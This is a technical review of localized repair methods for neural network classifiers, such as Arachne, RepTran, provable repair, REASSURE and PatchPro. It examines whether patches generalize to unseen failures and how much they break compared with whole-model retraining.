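Holding back some of the failures is a good test of whether a patch has memorized individual images, but a much weaker test of whether it has corrected whatever made the network confuse cats with dogs. Suppose a patch adds a constant $c$ to the "cat" score on every input. It corrects exactly those cats for which "dog" was leading by less than $c$. The seen and unseen cats come from the same test set, so the patch will correct about the same share of each group, and the ratio of unseen to seen repair rate will be close to 1. This is better than the 0.86 that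 Arachne's patches achieved on cats classified as dogs. Yet the patch only makes the network more likely to output "cat" for any image, so it also misclassifies the dogs for which "dog" was leading by less than $c$.

Arachne's patches may have worked partly in this way, since at $\alpha = 10$ accuracy on cats rose and accuracy on dogs fell by a similar amount. Moving the boundary between two classes can raise the repair rate for one failure type, but that rate doesn't measure the effect on inputs on the other side of the boundary.

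Sohn and colleagues repaired a text classifier that labeled negative tweets about airlines as neutral. The patch also reduced this error on unseen tweets. It corrected tweets whose labels human annotators had been confident about, while the remaining errors tended to be ambiguous tweets. The patch therefore seems more discriminating than a plain shift toward "negative". But such a shift could produce the same pattern, because the classifier may well favor "neutral" on barely negative tweets by too large a margin for the shift to overcome.

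The choice of networks also limits the result. The CIFAR-10 classifier had only one convolutional layer, which applies small filters across the image, and one further hidden layer, and its test accuracy was only 72.5%. A study by You and colleagues found that existing repair methods become less effective as models get more complex. The researchers also picked each network from its training run by its accuracy on the full test set, including the half they later used for evaluation. You and colleagues criticize other repair studies for related uses of test data. I expect this had little effect on the seen and unseen rates here, because the choice favored both halves equally and was made before any repair, but the evaluation half had still influenced which networks were tested.

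### Larger networks and more weights

*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) tested localized repair on a Vision Transformer, a much larger and more modern image classifier. Its test accuracy was 91% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 86% on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The researchers set aside a fifth of the original training images for repair and measured repair rates on separate test images. Their method changed 472 weights in the network's last block, or 0.01% of the weights in the part they were editing, and repaired 74.7% of unseen targeted failures on average. Arachne, which selected about 11 weights in the same part of the network, repaired 17.1%.

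The 18 repair tasks covered three kinds of target, with six tasks each. Averaging the published results by kind gives:

| Failures targeted | RepTran, unseen repair rate | Arachne, unseen repair rate | RepTran, break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true class, one wrong prediction | 87.6% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| One true class, any wrong prediction | 88.8% | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Any true class, one wrong prediction | 47.6% | 8.3% | 1.2% |

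Both tools did worst when the true classes varied, which supports the idea that coherent failures are easier to repair. But when the true class was the same, RepTran did equally well whether or not the wrong predictions varied. Raising a single class's score can correct all of those failures, whatever the network had mistaken them for. It can also make the network assign inputs from many other classes to that class, and the break rate was highest for these tasks. This pattern is consistent with patches working largely by moving class boundaries.

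Most of Arachne's deficit came from the number of weights it changed. When Ishimoto and colleagues modified Arachne to let them choose this number, it came close to RepTran. They scored each method from 0 to 1, using the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of correct inputs left unbroken. On CIFAR-100, the modified Arachne scored 0.26 with 11 weights, 0.85 with 236 and 0.91 with 472, the same as RepTran with 472. Each repair task supplied between 14 and 56 failures, so 236 weights would normally be plenty to fit them in some arbitrary way. The patches evidently generalized anyway, and 11 weights seem to have been too few to repair much.

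Correcting every supplied failure didn't prevent a repair from fixing unseen ones. Ishimoto and colleagues also tried a version of PRoViT, another repair method for Vision Transformers, that trains the whole edited part of the network until it classifies all the supplied failures correctly. Its repair rate on unseen failures was on average 10% higher than RepTran's in relative terms. They describe this version as overfitting, but only its break rate, which was 20% higher on average, could support that description. One task, where the break rate was more than three times RepTran's, accounts for over half of the increase.

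Changing $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 had no measurable effect in RepTran's experiments, probably because RepTran divides each of the two sums in the fitness by its number of inputs. With 19 failures and roughly 9,100 correct inputs, one failure then counts as much as about 480 correct inputs even at $\alpha = 1$. In Arachne's formula, one failure counts as much as ten correct inputs at $\alpha = 10$.

### How many failures does a repair need?

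These experiments don't show whether repairing with more failures fixes more unseen ones, because none of them varies the number of failures while keeping the network and the failure type fixed. Repairs based on five failures removed about a fifth of the unseen errors in the first Arachne experiments, and repairs based on about 104 removed 71% in the later ones, but the networks, the search method and the fitness formula also changed. In the RepTran experiments, the kind of failure mattered more than the number. The unseen repair rate was lowest, at 14.4%, for the task with the most failures, 56 images from various classes that the network had assigned to the same wrong class. It reached 82.5% for the task with the fewest, 14 failures of a single type.

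Supplying the same difficult examples more often may not help. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes networks for tasks small enough to check every legal input. The repairs were retraining with extra difficult examples, not localized patches, but the exhaustive check shows whether they generalized. In a counting task with 335,922 possible inputs, one network failed on 42. After retraining on an enriched mixture, all five networks trained from different random starting points had no failures. In a sorting task with 19,530 possible inputs, a similar repair corrected all five of the length-six inputs made up of one repeated value, in every network tested, but the total number of failures rose. A revised mixture with 30% targeted examples produced one network with no failures and another with 68. When the share was raised to 50%, every network had failures, including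 14 in the one that previously had none. The paper's analysis suggests that the repeated difficult examples had crowded out other training inputs.

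## Does a guarantee on the repaired inputs extend to nearby ones?

A guarantee on the repaired inputs usually doesn't extend to nearby ones. The search methods in the last section give no guarantee about any input. Other methods prove something about the repaired network, but what this implies for an input just outside the set the proof covers depends on the kind of guarantee.

A point guarantee ensures that the repaired network is correct on every input in a finite list. It doesn't cover any other input, even one that differs from a listed input by a single pixel. A region guarantee ensures that the network is correct on every input in a region, such as all the images between a clear photograph and a foggy version of it. It covers near-duplicates that fall inside the region, but not those just outside it. A locality guarantee ensures that the repair doesn't change the network's outputs outside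 a region. Inputs just outside the region that the network already got right therefore stay right, but those it got wrong stay wrong.

Only a guarantee that covers a whole region of inputs can prove that a repair fixes an unseen failure, and only if the repairer chose a region that includes that failure. Experiments are needed to tell whether a repair also works on inputs outside its guarantee.

### Five-weight patches for aircraft advisories

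ACAS Xu is a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft (its position, its heading and both speeds) and picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, patched one of these networks by changing up to five weights.

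They fixed the heading and the speeds, leaving a two-dimensional slice where each point is a position of the intruder, and mapped the network's advisories on it. Three features looked suspicious: pockets of strong turns inside areas of weak turns, a band behind and to the left of the aircraft where "weak left" would turn it toward the intruder, and a lopsided boundary between strong left and strong right. For each feature, they wrote a specification of where the advisory should change and where it should stay the same.

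The algorithm changes one weight at a time. For any given weight, a range of changes satisfies each constraint, so the algorithm searches all the weights it may edit for the change that falls within the most ranges. It applies that change and repeats. To test generalization, the researchers redrew the map with both aircraft flying 50 km/h faster. The table gives the share of constraints the network violated on each slice.

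| Specification | Patched slice, before and after | Faster slice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 0.4%, 0.006% | 0.7%, 0.3% |
| Band | 0.4%, 0.02% | 0.3%, 0.2% |
| Symmetry | 11.5%, 3.0% | 11.1%, 4.4% |

The patches partly carried over to the faster slice. The pockets patch removed nearly all the violations on its own slice and a bit more than half on the faster one. The symmetry patch removed about 74% and 60%, respectively. The band patch removed about 95% on its own slice, but its improvement on the faster slice is too close to the rounding error in the published figures to estimate well.

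The symmetry patch also introduced a new fault on the faster slice, where a small area of "strong right" appeared inside what had been "weak left". Anyone who checked only the patched slice would have missed it, even though the two slices differ by only 50 km/h.

### From listed points to whole regions

These patches left some constraints violated even on their own slice. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 provable repair method either satisfies every constraint or proves that no repair to the chosen layer can. It uses the decoupling described earlier, which stops edits from switching neurons on or off. The output on any input therefore changes in direct proportion to the weight changes.

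This turns the repair into a linear program, which minimizes a quantity subject to inequalities that contain only weighted sums. Standard software solves linear programs quickly. Requirements on a classifier's output fit this form, since "the cat score exceeds the dog score" is one such inequality.

Take the toy network mentioned earlier, which reads a single number $x$. Its output is $-x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and stays at −1 from there to 2. Suppose the output at 0.5 must lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the changes to the weights entering two of the neurons and $\Delta_4$ is the change to a constant, the repaired outputs are

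$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes is $\Delta_2 = 0.6$, $\Delta_3 \approx 1.13$ and $\Delta_4 = 0$. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, so both requirements hold, with each output at the edge of its permitted range.

The original output stays between −1 and −0.5 for all inputs between the two listed ones. The repaired output falls to −1.6 as $x$ approaches 1 and then jumps to about −0.47 just past it. Two inputs on either side of 1, however close together, now get outputs more than 1.1 apart. The jump occurs because the third neuron still switches on at 1, but its edited value no longer starts from zero. Fu and Li object to decoupled repair partly because it makes the network discontinuous in this way.

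Region repair needs one more step, which reduces the infinitely many inputs in a region to a finite number of checks. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's output is a straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5, and a straight line stays between two limits if both its ends do. Checking the ends of the two lines is therefore enough to cover every input in the range. Decoupling is also needed here, because an ordinary weight change could move the point where the lines meet. In higher dimensions the lines become flat-sided pieces and the ends become corners, but the argument is the same.

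The smallest repair in this case is the 0.2 change to one weight described earlier. Just outside the region, its effect depends on which edge one crosses:

| Input | Output before | Output after | Within −0.8 to −0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, below the region | −0.45 | −0.36 | Before the repair only |
| 0.5, lower edge | −0.5 | −0.4 | Before and after |
| 1.5, upper edge | −1 | −0.7 | After the repair only |
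| 1.6, above the region | −1 | −0.68 | After the repair only |

The repair also fixes every input from 1.5 to 2, which it was not required to do, but it breaks inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 that met the limits before. Any other repair of this layer would break those inputs too. Between 0 and 1, the output depends only on the weight that this repair edits, and the limits at 0.5 and 1 can both hold only if that weight changes by exactly this amount.

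Provable repair is local in a different sense from the five-weight patches, since it may change every weight in the layer it edits.

The regions are also limited to one or two dimensions, because the software that finds the linear pieces could not handle more on networks of this kind. A two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu's five-dimensional input space contains infinitely many encounters but has no volume. An encounter that differs from the slice by 1 km/h lies outside the guarantee, as does practically every real encounter.

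### Results on unseen inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the 2021 method on three tasks. They measured drawdown on inputs unlike the repaired ones and, where they could, generalization on inputs like them.

| Task | Inputs given to the repair | Unseen failures | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 to 752 images | Not tested | 1.1 to 5.3 points |
| Foggy digits | 100 lines from clear to foggy images | Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4% or 65.5% | 2.4 or 5.9 points |
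| Aircraft advisories | 10 two-dimensional slices | 5,176 of 5,466 corrected | 0 of 5,466 |

The photographs came from a collection of images that commonly fool classifiers. The network, SqueezeNet, recognized 18.6% of them before the repair. The images shared no feature from which a repair could generalize, so the researchers built no generalization set. With all 752 images, a complete repair was possible in 7 of the 10 layers they tried, which is consistent with the earlier argument that enough free weights can fit almost any list of failures. The drawdown figures are for the layer with the least drawdown, and repairs to early layers caused far more.

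For the foggy digits, each line ran from a clear image of a handwritten digit to a foggy version, and the repaired network provably classified every image along it correctly. The test used 10,000 foggy images of other handwritten digits. The two accuracies in the table come from two separate repairs, one to the second layer and one to the third. Even with the better repair, the network misclassified about a third of the test images.

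This experiment also varied the number of failures used for the repair, with the same network and kind of failure. Repairing the second layer with 10 lines raised accuracy on foggy images by 30.7 points. The gains with 25, 50 and 100 lines were 35.5, 38.3 and 42.9 points, so using ten times as many lines added only about 12 points.

The guarantee doesn't seem to produce the generalization. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on the failures, provides no guarantee about the lines, yet it did better than the guaranteed repair on foggy images outside them. With 100 lines and the better of two settings, it reached 79.5% on foggy images and lost 3.2 points on clear ones. Under the other setting, it lost 31.4 points.

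The ACAS Xu result looks the most impressive. Only the last layer could be repaired, and that repair corrected 94.7% of the unseen counterexamples without breaking any of the correct inputs tested. But all the counterexamples violated the same safety requirement, which allows either of two advisories, and the researchers sampled the correct inputs in a similar way. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the repair breaks correct outputs in encounters to which the requirement doesn't apply.

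In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the same method on 35 ACAS Xu networks that violated another requirement. It corrected 97.3% of unseen counterexamples on average, but it also changed the advisory on 88.8% of 5,000 test inputs. A changed advisory isn't necessarily wrong, and these inputs have no agreed correct answers. Still, a repair can have zero drawdown against a requirement while changing much of the network's behaviour.

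### Confining the change to one linear region

REASSURE, Fu and Li's method, limits where the output changes instead of which weights change. It keeps the original network and adds a small patch network that is active only around the failing input's linear region. This region is the set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off, and the original network behaves as a single linear function within it.

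The patch has two parts. One is a linear correction $p(x)$ that brings the outputs in the region within the requirement, with the largest change as small as possible. The other is a support function $g(x)$, which equals 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 outside. For a single output, the repaired network is

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \max(0,\;p(x) + K g(x) - K) - \max(0,\;-p(x) + K g(x) - K)$$

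where $K$ is at least as large as $p(x)$ ever gets in either direction. Inside the region $g$ is 1, so the $K$ terms cancel and the added part equals $p(x)$. Where $g$ is 0, both maxima are zero and the output doesn't change.

In their example, the output must stay between 0 and 2 for inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that each range from 0 to 1, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. Adding the correction for that region, $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, lowers the output there to 1.7. The point (0.5, 1) lies on the region's edge and gets the full correction of −0.75. Outside the region, with the slope they use, the correction shrinks to about −0.24 at (0.475, 1) and to zero by (0.45, 1).

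If the slope is steep enough, linear regions that don't touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs. Outputs in adjoining regions may change slightly, but an adjoining region that met the requirement before still meets it. The repair therefore can't create new violations of the requirement, which is much stronger protection than a small weight change offers. However, failures in other regions should remain, and several results can be used to check whether they do.

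The clearest evidence comes from a digit classifier with 98.0% accuracy on its test images. Fu and Li repaired 10, 20, 50 or 100 of its failures from the test set, and accuracy on the same test set rose to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%, respectively. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so fixing 100 of them adds exactly one percentage point. Apart from rounding, the repaired images account for the entire gain. The 100-image repair left out about 100 other failures, and the net number of additional images fixed was close to zero.

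Their experiment on a simplified collision-avoidance network supports the same conclusion. The network violated a requirement to advise "strong right" in 87 linear regions. Repairing ten of them with REASSURE changed outputs across the area covered by the requirement by only about 0.00001 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Provable repair of the same ten regions changed them by 0.316. REASSURE produced a comparable change, 0.459, only when each of the 87 regions had its own patch. It never broke any of 79 correct regions under the mirror-image requirement, whereas provable repair broke up to 8% of them when applied to the first hidden layer and up to 66% when applied to the last layer.

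Chi and colleagues tested for unseen failures right next to the repaired ones. They took correctly classified images of digits and altered them slightly until the network failed, with a cap on the change to any pixel. After repairing one altered version of each image, they tried ten other failing versions within the same cap. These are the results for 200 repaired failures:

| Network and pixel cap | REASSURE, new failures fixed | REASSURE, drawdown | Provable repair, new failures fixed | Provable repair, drawdown |
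|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 0.05 | 8.5% | 0.0 | 42.6% | 39.5 |
| Large, 0.05 | 7.3% | 0.0 | 58.9% | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, 0.05 | 50.9% | 0.0 | 79.8% | 1.0 |
| Small, 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.0 | 26.1% | 62.8 |
| Large, 0.3 | 1.6% | 0.0 | 40.8% | 28.5 |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 3.6% | 0.0 | 69.4% | 36.8 |

REASSURE did no measurable damage but fixed few of the neighbouring failures, especially when the neighbourhood was large. Provable repair fixed more in every row, but often lowered accuracy substantially. In two rows it fixed well over half of the new failures while lowering accuracy by one point, though Chi and colleagues reported only its best layer. In the last row's setting, Tao and colleagues' method fixed 78.2% while lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. A patch that spreads can therefore fix distant failures, which a confined patch cannot, without necessarily doing much damage.

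A repair that fixes most of the sampled neighbours can still leave failures nearby. A strong automated attack on the repaired digit classifiers found a failure within the cap around every image repaired by REASSURE and around at least 97.5% of those repaired by provable repair.

Chi and colleagues report that, on the 35 ACAS Xu networks, REASSURE fixed 92.2% of unseen counterexamples and changed 85.1% of test outputs. A repair confined to a few linear regions shouldn't do either unless those regions cover most of the test inputs. The slope may have been too shallow, which would let the patches change outputs outside their regions. Fu and Li prove that a steep enough slope exists but don't say how steep it has to be. Until someone explains this result, the 88.8% for provable repair in the same table also deserves some doubt.

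REASSURE can also start its patch at a later layer, which confines the change to inputs with similar activations instead of similar pixels. Fu and Li suggest that this might fix undetected failures with similar features, but they leave this to future work. Patching at a later layer lowered accuracy on photographs from 83.1% to between 81.3% and 82.5%.

### Assigning patches to new inputs

Chi and colleagues designed PatchPro to provide both a region guarantee and wide coverage. Like REASSURE, it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds patch networks. Each patch covers the neighbourhood of one image, which includes every version of the image within the pixel cap. During training, a verification tool computes an upper limit on how far each wrong class's score could exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the neighbourhood. Training lowers these limits, and once none is above zero,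 the patch provably protects the whole neighbourhood.

An image outside all of these neighbourhoods has no patch of its own. PatchPro uses the original network's prediction for the unaltered image and switches on every patch it built for images with that prediction. If the network labels a new image "7", all the patches for sevens add their outputs to its scores. Any altered version of the image gets the same patches.

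With this rule, the repaired digit classifiers withstood the attack on 91.3% to 98.3% of 10,000 test images. For two larger classifiers on CIFAR-10, the figures were 93.4% and 88.3%, but on those networks PatchPro works in a later layer and gives no proof. PatchPro did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images in any of these tests.

On CIFAR-10, these numbers equal the two networks' ordinary accuracy. They are the same for both sizes of pixel cap and whether PatchPro had 50 failures or 1,000. This is because the assignment rule chooses patches using the original network's answer for the unaltered image, so the patches only need to push the scores toward that answer. A rule that looked up the prediction for the unaltered image and repeated it for every altered version would do just as well.

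In practice an altered image may arrive without the original. The network may then misclassify it and activate patches for the wrong class. Chi and colleagues suggest a separate detector that recognizes altered images and recovers their correct class. The reported figures therefore depend on information that a deployed classifier might not have and don't show that the patches themselves generalize.

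On ACAS Xu, PatchPro corrected all the unseen counterexamples and changed none of the test outputs. The safety requirement defines the region that the proof covers, so choosing the patch requires no guesswork. The unseen counterexamples lay inside that region, so the 100% correction rate follows from the proof and doesn't show generalization beyond it.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

Every result so far comes from scoring the network one output at a time. In a controller, each output also affects the next input. For example, an advisory that turns the aircraft changes the encounter, and so changes the network's next input. A patch can therefore lead a controller into states it did not reach before, even if the patch changes no output in those states.

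A perfectly local patch can keep its guarantee at the repaired point and still make a run worse. In an invented example, a controller should bring a reading down to 5. Starting from 10, it subtracts 2 and then 3, so the reading goes 10, 8, 5. A safety rule requires a drop of at least 4 whenever the reading is 10, so the patch changes only the output at 10, and the reading now goes from 10 to 6. If the controller has always given a wrong output at 6, that error never affected runs from 10 before the patch, but now it affects all of them.

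Short test runs can also miss a problem. In 2019, Sotoudeh and Thakur checked three trained controllers without repairing them. They computed, step by step, all the states each controller could reach from a set of starting states. The controller for an inverted pendulum first reached an unsafe state at the 51st step. Within an hour of computing, the check covered 25 steps for a quadcopter and 13 for a satellite and found no violation.

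Their method also suggests a useful guarantee for a patched controller. If every state reachable in one step from a safe set lies inside that set, the controller stays safe forever from any starting state in it, including states that nobody used in the repair. But the repairer has to compute the reachable states with the patch in place, because the patch can change them. The symmetry patch for ACAS Xu shows why this could matter. An aircraft that follows "weak left" into the new area of "strong right" would be told to reverse its turn, and testing isolated advisories on the patched slice would not reveal this.

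## What do patches break, and does changing the whole network do better?

Localized patches often break about as many inputs as they fix, and sometimes several times as many. The clearest evidence comes from Arachne, whose factor $\alpha$ sets how much a failing input counts relative to a correct one. Sohn and colleagues varied $\alpha$ while repairing the most frequent failure type in each dataset, which in CIFAR-10 was cats classified as dogs. With $\alpha = 10$, the patch raised accuracy on unseen cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unseen dogs by 37. With $\alpha = 1$, it repaired only 5.7% of the cats and broke 3.8% of the dogs.

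The same thing happened on Fashion-MNIST. With $\alpha = 10$, accuracy on shirts rose by 18.8 points and accuracy on T-shirts fell by 24.4, while with $\alpha = 1$ neither accuracy changed by more than one point. The traffic-sign classifier showed the same pattern, but with much smaller changes.

### A moved boundary

These numbers look like the result of moving the boundary between two classes, which is the set of inputs on which their scores tie. Raising the "cat" score on every image would do this, correcting some misclassified cats but causing some dogs to be classified as cats. Training tends to leave the boundary where a small shift fixes about as many cats as it breaks dogs, since otherwise a shift would have reduced the total error. A larger shift breaks more dogs for each cat it fixes. Suppose that "dog" leads by less than 0.5 on 60 cats and 60 dogs, and by between 0.5 and 1 on another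 30 cats and 100 dogs. Raising the "cat" score by 0.5 fixes 60 cats and breaks 60 dogs, while raising it by 1 fixes 90 cats and breaks 160 dogs.

Arachne's results on CIFAR-10 fit this picture when the percentages are converted to counts. The evaluation half of the test set has about 500 images of each class, so the patched network classified about 200 more cats correctly and about 185 fewer dogs. The original network had mistaken only about 104 of the 500 cats for dogs, which was the error the patch was built to fix. The patch corrected about 74 of these, so about 2.5 dogs were lost for each one. At least 96 of the 200 must have been cats mistaken for other classes, such as frogs or deer. Lowering the "dog" score couldn't have corrected those, so the patch must have raised the "cat" score relative to other classes too.

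A patch can still be worthwhile if the mistakes it fixes matter more than the ones it introduces. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a network that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. They also repaired a classifier that labeled faces as male or female and misclassified women far more often than men. Women appeared in 22% of the photographs. The patch cut the error rate for women from 13.2% to 11.5% but raised the rate for men to 5.6%, from either 1.8% or 2.7% depending on which of the conflicting published figures is used. Because the photographs show more than three men for every woman, the patch added six to eight errors on men for each error it removed on women. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse at recognizing men.

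### Checking the break rates

Arachne's repair of a random tenth of all failures also did more damage on CIFAR-10 than the paper's text suggests. The text gives a break rate of 0.3%, but the results table gives 0.031, or 3.1%. The table's figure fits the paper's report that the number of correct images fell by 14.4 on average. The classifier started with about 7,250 correct images and 2,750 failures, and the patches corrected 7.4% of all the failures, or about 200 images. At a break rate of 0.3%, they would have broken only about 22 images, and the number of correct images would have risen. At 3.1%, they would have broken about 225, which gives a small net fall.

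| Assumed break rate | Images fixed | Images broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | about 204 | about 22 | about +181 |
| 3.1% | about 204 | about 225 | about −21 |

Only 3.1% comes close to the reported loss, and rounding in the published rates explains most of the remaining difference. The patches therefore broke slightly more images than they fixed. On Fashion-MNIST, the text and the table both give 0.7%, which also fits the reported net loss of about 17 images.

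Arachne repaired far more of the targeted failures than Apricot, which changes weights throughout the network, but Arachne also lowered test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, by 0.8 points on average and 2.4 at worst. Apricot raised test accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. All of that gain came from one classifier, and Apricot slightly lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs.

### Using the training history to limit the damage

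NeuRecover tries to avoid breaking correct predictions by comparing the network with a saved version from one training pass earlier. During that pass, the network started misclassifying some images it had classified correctly, and started classifying correctly others it had gotten wrong. NeuRecover looks for weights that changed a lot and matter to the newly misclassified images, and it leaves out weights that matter to the newly correct ones. A weight counts as mattering to a group of images only if it ranks near the top both by gradient and by contribution to the output on those images.

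NeuRecover also searches for new values differently from the original Arachne. Both tools use particle swarm optimization, in which candidate patches move toward the best values found so far. The original Arachne scored a patch partly by how many failures it fixed and how many correct inputs it preserved, so the score depended on how many inputs of each kind the repairer supplied. NeuRecover instead uses the fractions of failures fixed and correct inputs preserved. It also chooses the correct inputs with the largest errors, because these probably lie near a boundary and are the easiest to break.

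*NeuRecover* tested the tool on nine combinations of three architectures and three image datasets. For the six combinations with CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, it also targeted cats classified as dogs or shirts classified as T-shirts. The averages below come from the published results for those six. The repair rates appear to cover all misclassified cats or shirts, whatever label the network gave them.

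| Method | Repair rate for the targeted class | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 5.9% | 0.9% | −0.04 points |
| Arachne, re-implemented | 36.5% | 8.9% | −3.6 points |
| Retraining | 18.3% | 5.7% | +0.1 points |

NeuRecover broke far fewer inputs than either alternative, but it also fixed far fewer. Retraining here meant starting again from the initial state with the failures and some correct images added to the training data. Some of the breaks from retraining probably have nothing to do with the repair, since two training runs on slightly different data usually disagree about some images. The paper describes such a "shuffling effect", in which many images of the same class go from right to wrong while many others go from wrong to right. These new failures add work for anyone who has to recheck each one in a safety review, even if accuracy stays the same.

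Retraining did better when the target was failures of any type. On average across the nine combinations, it repaired 29% of failures, broke 4.5% of correct inputs and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. NeuRecover repaired 11%, broke 3.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The networks had trained for only ten passes, and two had accuracies of 54% and 58%, so they may have benefited more from extra data than fully trained networks would.

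The training history also seems to explain only a small part of NeuRecover's low break and repair rates. When the researchers stopped excluding the weights that mattered to improved images, the average break rate rose from 3.8% to 5.4% and the repair rate from 11.1% to 13.8%. When they kept the weight selection but went back to Arachne's scoring formula, the break rate rose to 15.6% and the repair rate to 23.6%. The formula therefore had a much larger effect than the history, as the researchers acknowledge.

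An independent study by You and colleagues casts doubt on NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne. They ran both tools on three of the same networks, using the later version of Arachne, which uses differential evolution. NeuRecover's negative flip rates were 1.4%, 1.0% and 1.4%, and Arachne's were 0.4%, 0.2% and 0.8%. The high break rates in the original comparison may therefore be specific to the older version of Arachne, which the NeuRecover researchers had to rebuild from its description because its code wasn't available.

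### Sixteen methods under one protocol

The study by You and colleagues is the broadest comparison of localized repair with changes to the whole network. It covers 16 methods, of which six adjust the whole model, two work on layers and eight edit selected neurons or weights. One of the layer methods, REASSURE, adds a patch network instead of editing the existing weights. The researchers first reproduced each method's published results, then applied the method to five image classifiers, ranging from an eight-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

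The researchers repaired the networks using separate data, which for most classifiers was half of the original test set. They chose the best repaired network on separate validation images and measured the results on the remaining test images. This avoids the reuse of test images that they criticize in earlier studies. They ran each method three times on each classifier.

| | Whole model | Layer | Neuron |
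|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Repair rate | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Negative flip rate | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

On average, the whole-model methods repaired about twice as many failures as the neuron-level methods and slightly raised accuracy, though they also broke slightly more inputs. Their advantage is clearer in individual combinations of method and classifier. Ten of the 25 whole-model combinations repaired more than 5% of failures without losing accuracy, compared with only one of the 38 others.

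The study's printed formula for the repair rate divides by the total number of test inputs, but the reported values make sense only as shares of failures. The digit classifier started with 97.9% accuracy, so it failed on only 2.1% of its test inputs. Apricot's repair rate on it exceeded 70%, which would be impossible if the rate were a share of all test inputs.

The same check works for Arachne's ImageNet result, which had a repair rate of 0.34% and a negative flip rate of 0.11%. The network failed on about 7,075 of 25,000 test images. Taking the repair rate as a share of those failures and the negative flip rate as a share of all images, Arachne fixed about 24 images and broke about 28. This agrees with the reported fall in accuracy from 71.70% to 71.68%. If the repair rate were a share of all images, Arachne would have fixed about 85 and accuracy would have risen.

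Arachne left the ImageNet network almost unchanged, so this result is weak evidence about whether its patches overfit. The task also didn't suit Arachne, because the repair rate covered failures from 1,000 classes. In a small ten-class network, Arachne had already done far worse on a random mix of failures than on a single type. The study has no result for a single failure type on ImageNet.

### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

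A repair can change many predictions while accuracy stays nearly constant. Editable Training, a whole-model method that trains a network so that later edits are easier, fixed 36.5% of the failures of a classifier with 65.5% accuracy. It corrected about 12.6% of all test images but caused new errors on about 12.4%, so accuracy hardly changed.

A repair can also make correct answers more fragile. You and colleagues attacked each repaired network with small changes to its inputs, chosen to make it fail. On the digit classifier, Apricot reduced the attack's success rate by about 70%, to 23%. INNER, a neuron-level method, raised it to 99.7% there but lowered it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. HUDD, the whole-model method with the best accuracy results, made every network it repaired easier to attack, so changing the whole network does not protect against this kind of damage.

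One way to limit side effects is to keep the original network and combine its answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. You et al. tried several such schemes on a face classifier that Apricot had repaired. The schemes reduced the negative flip rate and the attack's success rate while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, both networks have to run on every input, and the researchers point out that the schemes reduce the side effects without addressing their cause.

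### The runs that the averages leave out

The averages make whole-model repair look safer than it was because they omit the runs that You et al. labeled "corrupted", in which the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. All five corrupted runs came from whole-model methods. Editable Training corrupted three of the five classifiers, and Apricot and HybridRepair each corrupted the ImageNet network. Apricot's published average negative flip rate of 2.25% equals the mean of its results on the other four classifiers.

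Including the five excluded runs would reverse the ranking on accuracy. Each lost at least 10%, so if the +0.17% average weights the 25 remaining whole-model runs equally, adding these five lowers it to −1.5% or below. That is worse than the −1.01% for neuron-level methods, which had no such losses. Leaving the runs out is defensible if the repairer will notice such a collapse on validation images and discard the network. But the published figure then covers only repairs that did not fail badly, and a reader could easily mistake it for the average over all attempts.

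The omissions also mean that the averages cover different networks for different methods. Three of the six whole-model methods and six of the eight neuron-level methods have a usable result on ImageNet, where repair was hardest, but neither layer-level method does.

Counting the corrupted runs as failures doesn't change the conclusion from the 63 combinations, since ten successes in 30 attempts is still much better than one in 38. The whole-model methods were more likely to produce a useful repair, but also more likely to ruin the network. Some took far longer. On CIFAR-10, Apricot took 227 hours, while Arachne took about 19 minutes.

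### Do local changes disrupt cooperation between neurons?

You et al. suggest that whole-model methods preserve accuracy because they adjust all the neurons together, whereas changing individual neurons may disrupt their "synergy" and lead to overfitting. This is plausible, since each neuron's weights were trained alongside the others'. But the study doesn't measure this synergy, and the methods it compares differ in several other ways that could produce the same results.

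Four of the six whole-model methods need additional data for the repair, while Arachne and several other neuron-level methods need only the training data and the network. FSGMix, for example, makes two altered copies of every training image and continues training on the enlarged set. Using many images, most of which the network already classifies correctly, provides more information about what the repair mustn't break.

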